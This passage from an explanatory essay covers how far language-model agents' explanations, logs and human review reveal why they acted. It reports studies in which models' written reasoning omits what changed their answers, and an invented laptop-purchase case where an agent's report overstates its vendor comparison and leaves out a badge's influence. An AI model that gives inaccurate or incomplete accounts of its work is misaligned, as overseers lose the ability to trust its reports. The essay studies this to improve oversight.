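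Developers can restore some starting conditions too. *Skill-V* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns outside the model, as versioned "contracts" that experience can contradict, and filters them by whether they apply to the task. These stored contracts are closer to SPARK's library of procedures. Developers can use the filter to explain why the model received a particular skill, but not what the model then did with it.

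### When the model writes its own reasons

ICEE took its reasons from the data that controlled CALO's actions. When a user asks a language model why it made a tool call, the model only generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the calculation behind the call. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, describes such explanations as unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

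Reasoning that the model writes *before* acting is more promising, because it becomes part of the text from which the model produces the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test of this influence, in which researchers inserted one sentence into an agent's unfinished reasoning, asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The sentence had less effect when the model already strongly favoured another move (a rank correlation of −0.42 over 201 cases) and when it was inserted late in the reasoning. So the written reasoning can steer the action, but some of it may come after the choice is nearly settled.

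Researchers can test for omissions by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making

498 × 12 × 7 = 41,832 runs.

When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9 per cent.

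Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. Young's rougher count, based on keywords, found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. These percentages depend on the method of counting. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also do not measure how often an office agent would misreport its reasons, since a planted hint in an exam question is an unusual kind of influence. But they show that a model can write a plausible argument for an answer and leave out what changed the answer.

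Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether language models playing Texas hold'em poker in a simulator made the move they had announced, and whether that move followed from their reasoning. When the models announced their decisions on a labelled line, their actions contradicted it in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases. When a cruder program inferred the decision from free text, the measured rate was 22 to 26 per cent, largely because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves.

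The steps before the decision were less reliable. Wang had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one hand it estimated a 42 per cent chance when it needed 16.7 per cent. Its own rule was to raise if the margin exceeded five points, but it only matched the bet, saying the hand was marginal. Such contradictions made up a third of the errors Wang could classify for Haiku, but only 8 per cent for another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner. Haiku chose the more cautious move in 217 of its 218 contradictions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

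Labelled lines would also be useful in an office. If an agent must write the price, the spending limit, the rule and its decision separately, ordinary software can catch an order that breaks the rule the agent wrote. But an agent may pass this check and still leave out whatever determined its choice.

To find the omitted influence, researchers can change the input and run the model again, much as Johnson proposed in 1994. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. The system collects 30 responses to a prompt, picks out an odd behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see what makes the behaviour more or less common. One model misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. In another case, a model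 invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues count the measured change as evidence, but not the written explanation their system produces from it. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the transcript alone. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, which is reasonable for a recurring fault or an expensive purchase, but not for every email.

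### What people catch when they supervise

CALO's users wanted to be able to check its work and override it. Several recent experiments let people check and override a language-model agent, and measured whether and how they did so.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people using an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans contained faults.

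Most people trusted the faulty plans. In the groups that could not edit them, between 79 and 97 per cent expected each one to produce a correct result. Letting people edit the plans did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the plan's quality on any task, and made it worse on one. Editing slightly improved one of the faulty plans but lowered the average quality of all three correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request.

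Control over individual actions helped on one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result 22 to 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for those who could not. Over all six tasks, however, people with both kinds of control got 56 per cent right and people with neither got 54 per cent, not a significant difference. Supervising also took more mental effort.

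The agent in that experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its error rates are out of date, but people may still have difficulty spotting errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

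Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who seldom did.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the failure and the fault. These numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the finding holds up, people will be least careful with agents that usually succeed.

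This changes the earlier calculation about checking a laptop order, which assumed that a ten-minute check catches every mistake. Let *d* be the share of mistakes that the check catches. Delegating with a check is then worth

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *D* + (1 − *d*) × *L*] − *c*.

If people caught mistakes in laptop orders at the rate they fixed hidden faults in code, *d* would be 28/71, or about 0.39. With the same invented costs as before, delegation would be worthwhile only if the agent were right more than 76 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the 80 per cent threshold with no checks than to the 17 per cent threshold with perfect checks. On these numbers, being able to check and override would protect CALO's users much less than they expected.

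Better displays might raise *d*. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the browser showed only two. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each to the relevant screenshots. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that a person buying a museum membership would not want to bring guests.

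With the new display, people correctly judged 77 per cent of the agent's answers, compared with 73 per cent using the ordinary log, too small a difference to mean much. They took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With so few participants, all these estimates are rough, and the data are compatible with no gain in speed. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a concern, because the display put a green tick beside any requirement listed as met in the agent's own account, even if the account was wrong.

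TaskVM's separate verifier avoids that problem. Yang and colleagues had 37 people use TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface, replaying the same agent actions in both. People reported significantly more trust with TaskVM, and more control over recovering from mistakes. Since the agent performed identically, the extra trust is deserved only as far as the interface helps people catch and reverse errors. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible, so users can see whether they can still cancel it.

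### Keeping records of models, memories and skills

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, the web consortium's provenance standard, to cover these agents. The format links each use of a tool to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an agent reads scores from a physical simulation and chooses how to print the next layer. Each decision feeds into later ones, so an error at layer 2 could affect the rest of the part. This workflow is still under development, but the researchers use an imitation of it to show how to trace a bad decision back to the sensor data and forward to everything it affected.

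One of their example queries is for the reasoning behind the agent's decision at layer 2. It retrieves the scores the agent had and the response the model wrote. The response is the model's own account, so the record shows what the model wrote and when, but not whether the account is true. *Agent libOS* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its log links model calls to tools and their effects and flags missing evidence, but the paper does not claim that the log shows why the model acted. *LEDGER* (2026) is for people reviewing finished work, and connects an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support them.

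Many agents also save notes, called memories, for later tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each memory's source, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and history of updates, along with how the agent transformed the original. This is close to what CALO needed for a learned procedure. Such records matter more for these agents because they usually write memories by summarising, and summaries tend to lose their sources, according to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026). The same survey notes a conflict between keeping a permanent history and letting users delete information about themselves.

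Asking the agent to cite its sources is only a partial solution. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that an agent's citations may cover only part of the history behind a memory, so a checker who reads only the cited passages may reject a valid memory. The checker may also accept a memory that is too broad. Suppose a user sends a message about laptops under $1,000, then writes in the next message, "one signature is enough for laptops." If the agent saves that sentence as a memory and cites the second message, the citation is accurate but the memory leaves out the price limit. The paper's audit method searches the earlier history for the memory's full support. An older memory drawn from the same messages does not count as independent evidence, because it may repeat the same misunderstanding.

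Learned procedures, or skills, also need version histories. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes skills from tools, which somebody else supplies and maintains. An agent can write a skill, revise it and use the revision in its next task, as CALO did with its procedures. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a system that keeps its skills fixed during each round of tasks, then revises them and records where each revision came from. The system scored higher with learned skills than without them in four groups of Linux applications, although differences at the start make the cause uncertain. In GIMP, an image editor, it sometimes accepted several revisions of a skill without fixing the task that had prompted them. Each version therefore needs its own test results, because a revision may not be an improvement.

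Authorship also matters when people share skills. Before letting a skill handle its purchases, a company would want to know who wrote it and which capabilities of the host system it is meant to use, such as running commands. All 163 skills in the public library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) have a version number, but four list no author, and only 100 list these capabilities.

### The laptop purchase again

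Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to get three quotes for a laptop, obtain approval and send the order to purchasing. Two days later it reports that it compared three vendors and chose vendor A because A was cheapest, that the manager has approved the purchase, that one signature is enough, and that purchasing has the order. The developers kept a full log, with a copy of everything the agent read. In this invented case, the log supports some parts of the report better than others:

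| The agent's report | What the log establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It compared three vendors | It opened pages from vendors A and B. The price for vendor C came from a search engine's summary | Whether vendor C would sell at that price |
| It chose A because A was cheapest | The prices were $1,450, $1,520 and $1,610, and A's was the lowest. A was also at the top of the results page, with a "recommended" badge | Which of these facts decided the choice |
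| The manager approved | The manager's account sent a reply reading "OK by me" | Whether the manager meant this as formal approval |
| One signature is enough | The model received this sentence from its saved memory, which cites a message the user sent in March | Whether the model relied on it, and whether it is company policy |
| Purchasing has the order | The purchasing system returned an order number, and a later search found the order there | Whether anyone has acted on it |

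The last line is the most reliable because its evidence comes from the purchasing system. The first line is misleading. A user who read only the report would have no reason to suspect this, but software could detect it by comparing the report with the list of pages the agent opened.

The second line is the kind of explanation that ICEE could have derived from an explicit rule to buy the cheapest laptop. Here it is true that A was cheapest, but the log cannot establish that this was the reason. Shopping agents do respond to other things. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a statistical model of an agent's choices among products on a page, in which each feature has a weight. In a test from September 2025, an "overall pick" badge had a weight of 2.183, and the logarithm of the price had a weight of −1.957. A badge could therefore make up for a price about

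e^(2.183 / 1.957) ≈ 3

times as high. By the same calculation, being in the first row made up for a price 40 per cent higher. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced this to about 23 per cent, but did not remove it. Telling it to prioritise price as well cut the value of the badge to about 4 per cent of the price.

To find out whether the badge mattered for this laptop, the developers could replay the choice from the saved pages, using a simulated ordering tool so that the agent places no real orders. Suppose the agent picks vendor A in 27 of 30 runs with the original page, but in only 12 of 30 after the developers move the badge to vendor B. That would mean the badge had a large influence that the agent's explanation left out. The result would show what the agent tends to do, but could not prove what happened in the run that placed the order. The test also requires the same version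 of the model, which its provider may have since replaced.

It is better to check for the signature before the purchase. If company policy requires two signatures for laptops over $1,000, developers can build that rule into the ordering tool so that it blocks the order until both are recorded. The tool would then have an explicit starting condition, like a procedure in SPARK, and its log would contain the true reason for accepting or blocking an order, whatever the model wrote. In this case, the tool would have blocked the order, and the user would have discovered the faulty memory before any money was spent. Someone still has to enter the policy correctly and keep it up to date. Such a rule also can't determine which laptop would suit the user best. To judge that choice, the user has only the agent's explanation, the pages it read and the results of the reruns.
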